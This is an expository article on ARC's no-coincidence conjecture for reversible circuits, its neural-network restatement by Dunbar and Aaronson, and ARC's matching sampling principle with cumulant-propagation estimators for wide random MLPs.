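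If NP ≠ coNP, a short list of local changes does not always connect an obfuscated circuit to an equivalent plain one. V could check such a list step by step, so it would be a short certificate that the two circuits are equivalent, and Jordan proved that deciding equivalence is coNP-complete. The result holds even if the plain circuit does nothing, because two circuits are equivalent exactly when running one forwards and then the other backwards restores every input.

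This is the best support for Aaronson's doubt, but it is not a counterexample, because V could run a circuit that does nothing and easily recognize it. A counterexample's gates and outputs would both have to look random, and there could be no usable record of how it came to have P.

### Very long proofs and irreducible computations

Another reader of ARC's post thought the general no-coincidence principle was almost certainly false because of Kurt Gödel's speed-up theorem. Gödel showed that some short statements have only astronomically long proofs in a given formal system. An example is a sentence that means "this sentence has no proof of fewer than 10^100 symbols". If the system proves only true statements, the sentence is true, so its shortest proof has at least 10^100 symbols.

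The reader also pointed to patterns that continue for a very long time before they break. For example, the logarithmic integral, the usual formula for estimating the number of primes up to x, overestimates wherever anyone has counted the primes, but it underestimates for some x below about 1.4 × 10^316. The reader argued that it would itself be an enormous coincidence if there were no surprising patterns whose shortest proof is astronomically long.

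Hilton replied that a reason need not be a proof and could instead be a heuristic argument. The squares of primes provide such a reason for the pattern in the number of primes, and they also explain Chebyshev's bias. The reader objected that any system of heuristic arguments would have its own Gödel statements.

We can test this objection on circuits. Let D be a circuit that reads n bits and outputs 1 if they encode a proof of a contradiction in some strong mathematical theory. If the theory is consistent, D always outputs 0, and ARC's translation turns it into a reversible circuit with P. Weaker theories may have no short proof that this circuit has P. V can accept it without such a proof, because V can recognize the translation by the first 2n bits, which stay unchanged. If the theory is inconsistent, V would be wrong to accept the circuit, but the 99% condition allows this kind of mistake.

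To threaten the conjecture, someone would also have to hide how the circuit was made. But if an efficient procedure did the hiding, its seed could again serve as the advice.

The same reader appealed to Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that often the only way to find out what a simple system will do is to run it. On this view, most true statements about such systems have no explanation beyond the fact that someone checked them. The reader's examples included simple programs that stop after exactly 100 steps.

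Hilton agrees that many such facts have no reason. As with P, he says a fact needs a reason only if it is too improbable to happen by chance for any description of that length. For example, among Turing machines (simple idealized computers) with five states and two symbols, the longest-running one that eventually stops does so after 47,176,870 steps. This fact needs no reason, because there are more than ten trillion such machines, and one of those that stop has to run the longest.

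The test rules out the examples from irreducibility, because none of them is improbable enough. But it doesn't prove that every sufficiently improbable event has a reason that V could check.

### What could settle the conjecture

Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues (2026) report in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model disproved another of ARC's formal conjectures with a counterexample, which they verified in Lean.

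The no-coincidence conjecture can't be refuted in quite this way. Suppose someone gave an efficient procedure for generating an infinite family of circuits, together with a proof that they all have P. The proof has a fixed length, so the advice for any circuit in the family could consist of the proof and the circuit's position in the family. V could check both and accept, so the family would not be a counterexample. A finite number of exceptions wouldn't refute the conjecture either, because V could contain a list of them.

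As ARC has pointed out, this rules out only explicit counterexamples. A less direct proof could show that every V misses some circuit with P, without identifying the circuit. But if P is rare, NP = coNP would imply ARC's conjecture, so such a disproof would also show that NP ≠ coNP and hence that the classes P and NP differ. A disproof that assumes some other unproved statement, such as the security of an obfuscation method, would be a more realistic hope.

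The conjecture may also be impossible to prove. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) thinks that, if true, it is probably independent of ZFC, the standard axioms of mathematics, so no one could prove or disprove it from them. To prove that a particular V works, we would have to show that none of the circuits it rejects has P. These circuits have no structure that V recognizes, and ARC expects that nobody could rule out one of them having P by chance. The expected number of such circuits is tiny, which is convincing evidence but not a proof. The mathematician John Conway called statements like this "probvious".

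For a particular V with explicit limits on its running time and the length of its advice, independence would imply that V works, because any failure would occur at some particular circuit size and a finite calculation could prove it. ARC considers it realistic to find a V that very probably works, even if nobody can ever prove it.

The conjecture could still have an ordinary proof if V can succeed without recognizing why P holds. The first version of the conjecture, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), was trivial because a simple sampling test could do this. That test does not work for P, but someone may find a cleverer one. ARC thinks the conjecture is more likely to be true for an unsatisfying reason than false for an unsatisfying reason.

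The V that looks for short descriptions could also be unsatisfying. If it worked, its advice would show that each circuit with P is unusual, but might not explain why it has P.

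## Restating the conjecture for neural networks

ARC wants explanations of neural networks and uses reversible circuits only as a stand-in. Aaronson says Christiano phrased his question in terms of circuits because random neural networks caused difficulties, and warns that circuits may differ from real networks in ways that matter. In an October 2025 paper, revised in January 2026, Dunbar and Aaronson identified which random networks avoid the main difficulty and restated the conjecture for those networks.

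### When all inputs give similar outputs

The networks in their paper consist of layers of n units. A unit in the first layer computes a weighted sum of the input numbers and applies a fixed function σ, the activation function, to the sum. Each later layer does the same with the previous layer's results, except that the last layer outputs its n sums without applying σ. A common activation function is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers by 0. In a random network, every weight is an independent draw from a normal distribution with mean 0.

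Suppose such a network reads 2n numbers, each +1 or −1. The counterpart of property P is that no input makes all n outputs negative. For any one input, each output is negative with probability 1/2, so all n are negative with probability 2⁻ⁿ. There are 2²ⁿ inputs, so we expect 2ⁿ of them to make every output negative, as with circuits. If the outputs for different inputs were independent, the chance that no input does this would again be about e^(−2ⁿ).

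However, the outputs can be far from independent. A network that gives the same output for every input almost always has P. Constant circuits caused the same problem for ARC's early versions of the conjecture.

The outputs do not have to be identical for this to happen. Suppose that, for any two inputs, the values of each output have a correlation of 0.9. Each output is then the sum of a part with variance 0.9 that all inputs share and a part with variance 0.1 that varies from input to input. The shared part is positive for about half of the outputs, and it is usually too large for the varying part to outweigh. In a typical network, the chance that a given input makes all n outputs negative falls from 2⁻ⁿ to about 25⁻ⁿ. There are only 4ⁿ inputs, so we should expect that none of them makes every output negative, and P normally holds.

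### How correlation passes from layer to layer

Let u and v be the sums that the same unit computes for two inputs x and y. Over the random choice of weights, u and v each have mean 0, and we can scale the weights so that each has variance 1. Let k be their correlation. In the first layer, u and v are exactly jointly normal, and k is the average product of the matching entries of x and y. For instance, two inputs of +1s and −1s that agree in three quarters of their entries have k = 1/2.

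For later layers, Dunbar and Aaronson use an approximation from a 2022 textbook by Roberts, Yaida and Hanin. The argument goes up one layer at a time:

1. If we hold the previous layer's values fixed, the sums in the next layer are exactly normal, because they are weighted sums with normal weights.
2. Their covariance is proportional to the average of σ(u)σ(v) over the n units of the previous layer.
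3. In a wide layer, this average is close to its expected value. Its variance is of order 1/n.
4. If we replace the average by its expected value, the sums in the next layer are again jointly normal, with an error of order 1/n.

To keep the variance at 1, we give each weight a variance of 1/(n·E[σ(z)²]), where z is a standard normal variable. The correlation in the next layer is then

C(k) = E[σ(u)σ(v)] / E[σ(z)²].

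The map C depends only on the activation function. For ReLU it is

C(k) = (√(1 − k²) + k(π − arccos k)) / π.

At k = 0 this gives 1/π, or about 0.32. Two uncorrelated inputs therefore become correlated after one step, because ReLU never outputs a negative number and so has a positive average.

Subtracting that average, 1/√(2π) or about 0.40, from ReLU gives a function with mean 0. This shifted ReLU keeps uncorrelated inputs uncorrelated and makes correlated inputs less correlated.

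| Steps of the map | ReLU, from 0 | ReLU, from 0.5 | Shifted ReLU, from 0 | Shifted ReLU, from 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.32 | 0.61 | 0 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.49 | 0.68 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.60 | 0.74 | 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.05 |

With ordinary ReLU, it takes about a dozen layers for two uncorrelated inputs to reach a correlation of 0.9, where P stops being rare. After 100 layers the correlation is about 0.996, and only about 3% of the outputs differ in sign between the two inputs.

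### Why the mean of the activation function decides

Dunbar and Aaronson's theorem is that the correlation between different inputs tends to 0 exactly when σ is nonlinear and has mean 0 for a standard normal input. (They exclude pairs of inputs in which one is a multiple of the other.)

The proof expands σ in Hermite polynomials, which begin 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. If u and v are standard normal variables with correlation k, the average of Heₘ(u)Heₙ(v) is 0 when m and n differ, and n!·kⁿ when they are equal. Write σ(z) as the sum of the terms aₙHeₙ(z)/√(n!). All the cross terms in E[σ(u)σ(v)] vanish, which leaves

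C(k) = (a₀² + a₁²k + a₂²k² + a₃²k³ + …) / (a₀² + a₁² + a₂² + a₃² + …).

The coefficient a₀ is the mean of σ. The coefficients in the formula for C are nonnegative and add up to 1, so C(1) = 1, which means identical inputs stay identical.

If the mean is not 0, then C(0) is positive, so a correlation of 0 becomes positive after one layer. The limiting correlation depends on the slope of C at k = 1. If the slope is greater than 1, the graph of C crosses the diagonal at some k* between 0 and 1, and repeated steps bring every correlation to k*. If the slope is at most 1, correlations tend to 1. ReLU has a slope of exactly 1, so its correlations approach 1 slowly, with a remaining gap of about 44/ℓ² after a large number ℓ of layers.

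If the mean is 0 and σ is nonlinear, then C(0) = 0, C(1) = 1, and C curves upward between these points. It therefore lies below the diagonal there, so each step reduces a positive correlation, which converges to 0. Negative correlations also shrink towards 0, because |C(k)| ≤ C(|k|).

Close to 0, the term in k outweighs the higher powers, so each layer multiplies the correlation by about a₁²/E[σ(z)²]. For the shifted ReLU, a₁ is 1/2 and E[σ(z)²] is 1/2 − 1/(2π), or about 0.341, so the factor is about 0.73. Ten layers shrink a small correlation to less than a twentieth of its original size.

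The nonlinearity condition is necessary because σ(z) = az gives C(k) = k, so the correlation never changes. Adding a constant b to this function is worse, because each step then moves the correlation closer to 1.

The function tanh, an S-shaped curve from −1 to 1, meets both conditions without a shift because it is symmetric about 0. Its factor is about 0.93, so it separates inputs much more slowly than the shifted ReLU does. GELU, a smooth variant of ReLU, has a mean of about 0.28 and needs a shift. Aaronson's account of the theorem gives the shift for ReLU as 1/√π, which is too large, and wrongly counts "the usual sigmoid function" among those with mean 0. That function runs from 0 to 1 and has mean 1/2, and after one step it gives two uncorrelated inputs a correlation of about 0.85.

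A shift does not change which functions a network can compute. Subtracting a constant c from every unit's result lowers each sum in the next layer by c times the total of the weights in that sum, and an ordinary ReLU network can do the same by adding a suitable constant (a bias) to the sum. The shift does change how a randomly chosen network behaves, but the conjecture uses that behavior only to define what counts as surprising.

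### The neural-network conjecture

Dunbar and Aaronson state their version, Conjecture 5.1, for random neural networks C with n inputs, n outputs and n units in each hidden layer. The weights are normally distributed, the activation function is tanh, and the depth is proportional to log n. C has property P if no input of +1s and −1s gives an output that is all negative. The conditions on V and its advice are the same as in ARC's conjecture.

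Aaronson suggests thinking of an all-negative output as the "bad" outcome, so that P means the network never produces it.

The depth has to grow with n because some inputs are very similar. Two inputs that differ in one of n entries start with a correlation of 1 − 2/n. For tanh, the slope of C at 1 is about 1.18, so while the gap between the correlation and 1 is small, it grows by about 18% per layer. For n = 1,000, the gap starts at 0.002 and takes around 40 layers to become large. Doubling n adds four or five layers.

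As printed, though, Conjecture 5.1 has too few inputs for P to be rare. Each of the 2ⁿ inputs is a hit with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so we expect only one hit. For a random function, the chance of no hits is about 37%, as it was for circuits that leave their first n wires unchanged and scramble the rest. V would have to accept every network with no hits, so it could not reject 99% of random networks.

The objection holds even if the network does not behave like a random function. Flipping the signs of all the weights into one output flips the sign of that output for every input, and the flipped weights are just as likely as the original ones. "All negative" is therefore as likely as any other sign pattern to be missing from the outputs, so the chance of P equals the average share of the 2ⁿ sign patterns that no input produces. For this share to be below 1%, almost every one of the 2ⁿ inputs would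 have to produce a different pattern, and nothing about a random network suggests that they do.

Aaronson's own description of the problem avoids the error by using 2n input bits and n outputs, which gives enough inputs for P to be rare. With that correction, the conjecture is a close analogue of ARC's. Dunbar and Aaronson offer it as the "correct" analogue for neural networks and hope others will follow it up, but they take no position on whether it is true.

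Another difference from the theorem is that the conjecture covers both x and its multiple −x for every input x. A tanh network without biases always gives opposite outputs for opposite inputs, so the correlation between the two outputs stays at −1 at any depth. This barely changes the probability of P, because its only effect is that x and −x cannot both be hits.

### How nearly independent the outputs are

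The theorem is much weaker than its counterpart for circuits. Gay and colleagues showed that the outputs of a random reversible circuit of polynomial size can be exponentially close to independent. Dunbar and Aaronson's approximation keeps terms of order 1/n and drops those of order 1/n², so it can only show that the dependence is polynomially small. They say exponentially small dependence may require exponentially wide layers.

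Errors of this size matter because a hit requires all n outputs to be negative. Take a network with 100 outputs and 100 units in each layer. The average of 100 random products typically differs from 0 by about 0.1, so two inputs commonly have a correlation of 0.1 in the last hidden layer even if the map C gives 0. This makes it 6% more likely that both inputs give a negative number at any one output. The increase compounds over the 100 outputs, making it about 480 times more likely that both inputs are hits.

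For circuits, near-independence of pairs was enough to prove that P is rare. The same proof does not work for a network whose layers are only as wide as its output, because random correlations are negligible only if the layers are much wider than n² units.

The proof also fails when there are more inputs than units in a layer. It inverts a covariance matrix that has a row and a column for every input. If the layer has n units, its values for any n + 1 inputs satisfy a linear equation, so the matrix has no inverse. The outputs for those inputs satisfy the same equation, so they cannot all be independent. The theorem can cover any fixed number of inputs, but not all of the exponentially many inputs in the conjecture at once.

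The theorem also restricts depth. Aaronson describes it as applying to networks exponentially wider than they are deep. A depth proportional to log n meets this condition, while in a deeper network small errors could build up. The Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* also studies random networks of this layered kind, called multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), but its question is how well one can estimate their average output.

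### A version for trained transformers

Even a fully satisfactory conjecture about random networks would concern an artificial property. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) most wants to explain why a trained network has such a low loss. In the comments on ARC's post, a reader argued that ARC should show that its abstract conjecture implies the result it actually wants, and sketched what that result might look like for transformers, the networks behind current language models.

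A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. The reader's sketch starts from some computable process that generates random text with much lower entropy than the uniform distribution, so the text is fairly predictable. A transformer T has the surprising property if its average loss on this text is low. The conjecture is that there is a deterministic polynomial-time verifier that accepts every such T when given the right advice, but that no advice makes it accept for 99% of transformers.

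If V always tests T on the same few texts, it may reject a T whose average loss is low, because T's loss on those texts could still be high. Advice avoids this problem. Let the advice π be a text, and let V run T on π and accept if the loss is below the threshold. If T's average loss is below the threshold, its loss on at least one text must be too, so some π makes V accept.

Random transformers would usually fail this test on every text. An untrained transformer with the usual initial weights spreads its probability fairly evenly over all tokens. With 50,000 tokens, a perfectly even spread gives a loss of ln 50,000, or about 10.8. If no token ever gets more than ten times its even share, the loss on any text is at least 10.8 − ln 10, or about 8.5. A good language model has a far lower loss, so V could meet both conditions with a threshold of, for example, 5.

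The sketch would therefore be true for a reason unrelated to explanations, like ARC's first version for Boolean circuits. Larger random weights would make untrained transformers' predictions more confident, and some texts would match those predictions by chance. But V could still require more evidence than one text, so it isn't clear that this change would make the conjecture informative.

| Version | What is random | What is surprising | Can test runs provide good evidence of it? |
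|---|---|---|---|
| Reversible circuits | The gates and the wires they act on | No input ending in n zeros gives an output ending in n zeros | No, because hits are too rare to find |
| Random networks, with 2n inputs | The weights | No input makes all n outputs negative | No, for the same reason |
| Transformers | The weights before training | The average loss on generated text is low | Yes |

In all three versions, V must accept every object with the surprising property, whether it arose by chance, by design or by training. The random objects only determine what V must reject. Low loss is an average over typical texts, whereas P is a claim about every input, so a single exception would refute it. Low loss is therefore more relevant to real networks but much easier to confirm without understanding the network.

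It is also unclear what an explanation of low loss would contain. Another reader asked whether saying that the network has memorized a compressed version of its training data and fills in the gaps would count as an explanation. Neyman replied that, by ARC's best guess, an explanation would model the distribution of the values inside the network. A language model succeeds partly because it has learned facts such as that "Barack" is usually followed by "Obama". The explanation would have to include these facts too, so it would contain much of what the network has learned.

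## From explaining coincidences to matching random sampling

Test runs can confirm that a trained network has a low loss without explaining why. In *Competing with sampling* (November 2025), the Alignment Research Center (ARC) made test runs the benchmark to match. Its matching sampling principle is that, with the same amount of computing, reasoning from a computation's internal structure can predict its average output at least as accurately as running it on random inputs. ARC has organized its research around this principle since 2025.

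ARC is mainly interested in outputs that record whether a catastrophe has happened, because the average of such an output is the probability of a catastrophe. Sampling is a poor way to estimate small probabilities. Suppose a catastrophe happens only when three independent conditions all hold, each with probability one in a million. A catastrophe then has probability 10^(−18), and we would need about 10^18 random inputs to see one. Someone who knew about the three conditions could estimate each probability separately, with about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

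### The statement

Let M be an architecture, such as a type of network, circuit or program, with parameters θ, such as a network's weights. M takes two random inputs, a context c and an input x, and outputs a number. The task is to estimate M's average output over x for a given c. An estimator G takes θ, an advice string π, the context c and a tolerance ε.

The principle is that every architecture has an estimator G with the following property. For all parameters θ there is some π, at most a constant factor longer than θ, with which G meets three conditions for every ε > 0:

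1. G runs in time at most proportional to 1/ε² runs of M.
2. Its squared error, averaged over random contexts, satisfies

   E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M(c, x))].

3. G is "mechanistic".

The first two conditions describe the running time and accuracy of sampling with N = 1/ε² random runs. The average of N runs has an expected squared error of 1/N times the variance of a single run. For ε = 0.01, G may take about as long as 10,000 runs, and its squared error must be at most 1/10,000 of that variance.

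The context c prevents π from just containing the answer. If c has 100 bits, there are 2^100 answers, far too many for π to list. G only has to be accurate on average over c because c might encode an arbitrary program, and π, which cannot depend on c, would not help with the hardest programs.

In the average-case form, θ is empty and the algorithm gets no advice. For a random network, c contains the weights, so the principle is that one algorithm can match sampling on average over random networks.

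For trained networks, a suitable π is useful only if someone can find it. ARC therefore has a "train and explain" form. A training algorithm T turns a random seed s into parameters θ. The seed determines the initial weights and the choice of training data at each step. An explaining algorithm E reads the same seed and produces π in at most a constant multiple of T's running time. The error is now averaged over both s and c.

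Giving E the seed avoids the problem of obfuscation. Michael Winer, a researcher at ARC, notes that most cryptographers believe one can rewrite any program so that no efficient observer learns more from the code than from its outputs. If a network's workings were hidden this well in its weights, E could not find them by studying the finished network. With the seed, E can instead follow the training and record structure as it appears.

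### Why structure might be as good as samples

*Competing with sampling* gives the example of a circuit with 100 input bits that outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, where a simple heuristic argument predicts 50%. About 10,000 samples would reveal the difference. If the difference is too large to be chance, ARC expects it to have a cause that π can describe. For instance, several gates might share inputs, and G could correct its estimate for the resulting correlations.

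Alternatively, the output might depend only on the first 10 bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible values. The exact percentage has no further explanation, but π can include the fact that the other 90 bits don't matter, so G can try all 1,024 cases and get the exact answer.

If G has time to check only 512 cases, it can count the rest as half 0s and half 1s. Its expected squared error is then about 1/8,192, compared with 1/2,048 for 512 random samples. In this example, G's error is at most a quarter of sampling's however many cases it checks, and a much smaller fraction when it checks only a few cases or nearly all of them. ARC expects the advantage to be slight in some other cases, so the general principle is only that G can match sampling.

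### What "mechanistic" means

Random sampling meets the first two conditions, so the principle would be trivial without the third. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic". Loosely, a mechanistic estimator deduces the average output from the structure of the computation rather than inferring it from examples.

Winer's rule is never to assume that behavior we haven't seen resembles behavior we have seen. Under this rule, a low loss on 100 random inputs is no reason to expect a low average loss. The rule also applies to a network's parts and to anything complicated that someone derives from the network.

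Winer illustrates the rule with prime factors. Let λ(i) be +1 if the number i has an even number of prime factors, counting repeated ones, and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose we want the average of λ over all numbers up to 2^30, about a billion. Among the numbers from 1 to 8, three have λ = +1 (1, 4 and 6) and five have λ = −1 (2, 3, 5, 7 and 8), so the sum is −2. If we treated these eight numbers as representative, we would estimate the average as −2/8.

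A mechanistic estimator starts by presuming that λ is +1 and −1 equally often and that its values are unrelated. Knowing eight values then gives no information about the others, so each of those still has an expected value of 0. The estimate is −2/2^30, or almost exactly 0.

If λ behaves like a sequence of coin flips, the mechanistic estimate is far more accurate than the sampling one. After 1,000 randomly chosen values, the sampling estimate is typically off by about 0.03 and the mechanistic one by about 0.00003. The mechanistic estimator may choose its 1,000 numbers at random, as long as it does not treat them as representative. *Competing with sampling* gives a simpler test, which is whether an algorithm avoids random sampling, but says this is not entirely correct.

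The estimate would be bad if the values of λ were related in a way that made the unseen ones add up to a large total. In June 2026, Winer described their independence as unproved but a consequence of the Riemann hypothesis. Alpöge proved the hypothesis in November 2026, and the proof has been checked by computer. It implies that the sum of λ up to N grows barely faster than √N, about as fast as a sum of coin flips. This justifies the estimate, although it does not show that individual values are unrelated.

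Winer also thinks of mechanistic methods as breaking a computation into pieces that cannot "conspire". Each piece should be simple, and there should be no reason to expect errors in different pieces to be correlated. He concedes that his explanation will not give readers a complete sense of the concept. Christiano and colleagues left the same gap in 2022, when they could not define a "deductive" estimator.

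### The algorithm for wide random networks

ARC's most developed example is the multilayer perceptron (MLP). Dunbar and Aaronson fixed the inputs to such networks and studied how the outputs vary over random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) instead takes one network's weights as given and estimates its average output over random inputs. The networks have L hidden layers of n units, usually with ReLU activations. The weights are independent normal draws with variance 2/n, and the inputs are standard normal.

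The method is a form of cumulant propagation, which keeps track of cumulants up to some order K. For K = 1 it works as follows:

1. Start with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1 for every input.
2. Calculate the mean of each weighted sum in the next layer from the means in the previous layer. For its variance, multiply the average variance in the previous layer by the sum of the squared weights.
3. Treat each sum as normally distributed, and calculate the exact mean and variance of its ReLU under this assumption.
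4. Keep the mean for every unit, but only the average of the variances.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each hidden layer. The means of the final weighted sums are the estimates.

For K = 2, the algorithm keeps the covariance of every pair of units. When two sums pass through ReLU, it multiplies their covariance by the probability that the first is positive and by the probability that the second is positive.

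Consider both versions on a tiny network that computes ReLU(ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)). This equals ReLU(x), whose average is 0.399. Each inner ReLU has a variance of 0.341. With K = 1, the algorithm adds these to get a variance of 0.682 for the difference and estimates the average as 0.329. With K = 2, it also uses the covariance of x and −x, which is −1. Each is positive half the time, so it estimates the covariance after ReLU as −1/4. This raises the variance of the difference to 1.182 and the estimated average to 0.434. The error falls from about 0.070 to 0.035.

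The rule for covariances is only the first term of a series in powers of the covariance. In a wide random network, the covariance of two different units is typically of order 1/√n, so the later terms are small. But a unit's covariance with itself is its variance, which doesn't shrink as the network gets wider, so the algorithm calculates variances separately, as in step 3. At higher orders, it treats every cumulant in which a unit appears more than once similarly.

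When K is odd, the algorithm also keeps a single number that summarizes the next order, just as the K = 1 version keeps the average variance. When Wu and colleagues removed these two refinements, the squared error no longer fell as the width grew.

### Error and cost compared with sampling

With the refinements, the squared error for a fixed depth is of order 1/n^K. Sampling needs about n^K runs to reach this error, and each run takes about n² operations, for a total of about n^(K+2). Tracking cumulants up to order K takes about n^(K+1) operations, or about n^K if K is 3 or more and the cumulants are stored compactly.

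The target error may fall between two orders, and the algorithm must then use the higher one, so the guaranteed advantage is only a factor of n. Wu and colleagues prove this guarantee for polynomial activation functions, a fixed depth and a target squared error of order 1/n² or less. For larger target errors, they prove that the algorithm matches sampling.

They also tested ReLU networks, using about 17 billion samples per network to find the true averages. The results below compare the versions with compact storage to sampling on networks 256 units wide.

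| Hidden layers | Efficiency compared with sampling |
|---|---|
| 1 | The algorithm is exact |
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

These comparisons count arithmetic operations. In practice, the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling because ARC did not seriously try to optimize them for hardware.

The advantage is greater for rare events. Wu and colleagues replaced the last activation function with one that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so the averages were small probabilities. They gave the K = 3 algorithm about as much computation as drawing 5,695 samples. With that many samples, sampling is worse than guessing 0 for any probability below 1 in 5,695. The algorithm had a relative error of less than 30% for probabilities a hundred times smaller, and it still beat the other methods they tried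 for probabilities down to almost 1 in 57 million.

The method's error may grow with depth, while the error of sampling does not. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the method's squared error is at most proportional to (L/n)^K, so doubling the depth L could multiply it by eight when K = 3. In 2026 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) opened a contest to find better algorithms. In *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, ARC predicts that the best ones will avoid sampling entirely, though AIcrowd, the company that runs the contest, allows any method.

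The second phase used networks 1,024 units wide and 16 layers deep, according to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*. The computing budget was equivalent to about 65,000 runs per network. *Complementary Errors Beat Either Branch* (2026), a contestant's description of one entry, reports that a weighted average of covariance propagation (75%) and an improved form of sampling (25%) was more accurate than either method alone. This is only one entry, but it suggests that sampling can still correct errors in a fairly simple mechanistic estimate at this depth.

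The Alignment Research Center (ARC) has also worked on random problems outside neural networks. Its *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* covers averages of a product of many random factors. One example is the probability that a random point lies on the chosen side of each of k random planes through the origin. The factor for each plane is 1 if the point is on the chosen side and 0 otherwise. The paper's algorithm multiplies in one factor at a time, and after each step replaces the product with a simpler function that should give nearly the same final average.

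This approach roughly matches or beats sampling, up to logarithmic factors, for the random planes and for counting the solutions of random 3-SAT formulas. It is further behind sampling for permanents of random 0/1 matrices. If the entries are +1 and −1, matching sampling is trivial because the terms of the permanent are pairwise uncorrelated, so one can add up some of them and count the rest as 0.

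### Trained networks are much harder

The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* compares its result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, since every network starts out random. The inductive step would be a way to update the estimator's advice after each step of training.

Cumulant propagation works for wide random networks because high-order cumulants have little effect on the average. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and ARC hopes advice could identify them. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which only the second layer of weights is trained, but it had not solved even this case.

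*AlgZoo* is the Alignment Research Center's (ARC's) collection of very small trained models. For most of the larger ones, including one with only 432 parameters, ARC would consider matching random sampling "a major research breakthrough". Winer says that ARC does not yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of how to turn structure into advice.

ARC's earlier experiments on trained language models also had mixed results. In the talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton described tests on transformers with one to four layers. Methods that used the networks' internals estimated the probabilities of rare outputs better than plain sampling, but importance sampling, which picks inputs more likely to produce the rare output, did better still.

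### What remains of the conjecture

The conjecture about reversible circuits is that a suitable verifier exists. The matching sampling principle is also an existence claim, but researchers can measure each estimator's error and how much compute it uses. They can work on one architecture at a time and see how close they are to matching random sampling.

| | The no-coincidence conjecture | The matching sampling principle |
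|---|---|---|
| Object | Reversible circuits | Any architecture |
| Answer | Accept or reject | A number |
| Length of the advice | Polynomial in the size of the circuit | Proportional to the size of the parameters |
| Protection against misleading advice | No advice may work for 99% of random circuits | None |
| Precisely stated? | Yes | Except for "mechanistic" |

This kind of testing can confirm the principle for a particular architecture more easily than refute it. For example, a proof that some mechanistic algorithm matches sampling settles the average-case question for random MLPs of fixed depth. But even if nobody finds such an algorithm for deep networks, one might still exist.

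Both statements rest on the same belief. Winer writes that when a network's behavior is many standard deviations from an estimate that works for random networks, there must be a structural reason. ARC also uses the no-coincidence principle to justify the limit on the length of π, because it would be another outrageous coincidence if an object had far more structure than it takes to describe the object.

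The advice could still be a short description, such as a shorter program that quickly reconstructs θ. The estimator would check the program, then assume it has no further structure and treat it as a typical random program. This resembles the verifier that accepts a circuit when the advice is a short enough description of it. ARC has since said that the approach does not quite work as stated. For instance, if a network begins by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse, the useful compression may be of the scrambled result rather than of θ.

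The principle drops the requirement that the estimator can check its advice. Suppose a training algorithm tries many random parameters and keeps those with the highest average output. The average is then unusually high only because of this selection. The explaining algorithm can report the selection, but the estimator has to rely on the report without checking it, since checking could take |θ| times as long. In the conjecture, V cannot rely on unchecked advice.

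The new principle also does not obviously imply the old conjecture. Let M output 1 when an input to a reversible circuit is a hit. For a typical circuit, the average output and the variance are both about 2⁻ⁿ. An estimate of 0 has a squared error of 2⁻²ⁿ, which is small enough until the budget reaches about 2ⁿ runs. Zero is also the correct answer for a circuit with P. With a polynomial budget, G can therefore meet the error condition without distinguishing typical circuits from those with P.

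The principle is still very ambitious. It covers an architecture in which θ is an arbitrary program that must stop after a million steps. ARC points out that an estimator for this case could handle every other architecture, because one can rewrite any M and θ as a single program.

ARC's plan for trained networks depends on good explanations existing and on being able to find them. In *Returning to ARC*, Christiano (2026) thinks it very likely that all computational phenomena have good explanations, but he gives less than a 50% chance that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding the phenomenon.

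### The stronger conjecture that failed

In 2026 ARC tried to replace the word "mechanistic" with something precise. Random sampling has a squared error proportional to 1/N after N samples, so its squared errors for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on add up to an infinite total. Hilton and colleagues conjectured that there is always a mechanistic estimator for which this total is finite. This requires only a slight advantage over sampling. For instance, a squared error proportional to 1/(N(ln N)²) would be small enough.

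If the conjecture had been true, researchers could have searched for estimators with a finite total and hoped to find mechanistic ones among them. Hilton and colleagues found mechanistic estimators with this property for several problems, including the share of assignments that satisfy a random formula. But the counterexample that OpenAI's model found shows that such an advantage is not always possible. It refutes a version of the conjecture about computations with access to random functions, and makes it very likely that the main version is false. Refuting the main version may require assuming that some problem is hard to compute.

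The proposed test had another weakness. Quasi-Monte Carlo methods, which spread their test inputs more evenly than random sampling does, are not mechanistic, but they often have a finite total error too.

The counterexample does not refute the matching sampling principle, which does not require an estimator to beat sampling. Hilton and colleagues consider the counterexample only slight evidence against the principle, but stronger evidence against finding a simple formal substitute for it. Christiano describes a bolder belief at ARC, that mechanistic estimates improve faster than the best empirical method on every problem as computation increases. The counterexample makes this doubtful unless an advantage smaller than a logarithmic factor counts as "faster".

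The work took about a person-year. Hilton and colleagues now call it a strategic mistake, mainly because they could have predicted that AI systems would soon have a good chance of solving such a formal problem. ARC has since put more effort into conceptual work, writing and infrastructure, to prepare for AI systems that are even better at solving technical problems.

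## Who outside ARC took up the question

The conjecture appears to be open as of early December 2026. No proof or refutation has come to light, nor has a clever verifier that would make it trivially true. On 4 December, Hilton and colleagues announced a disproof of ARC's later conjecture about beating random sampling, but they mention no progress on the no-coincidence conjecture.

Few people outside ARC have written about the question. The main responses are de Bona's post on reducing the 1% error, Dunbar and Aaronson's paper on neural networks, and the comments under ARC's post. They refine the question or dispute its premise, but none answers it.

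### What ARC offered complexity theorists

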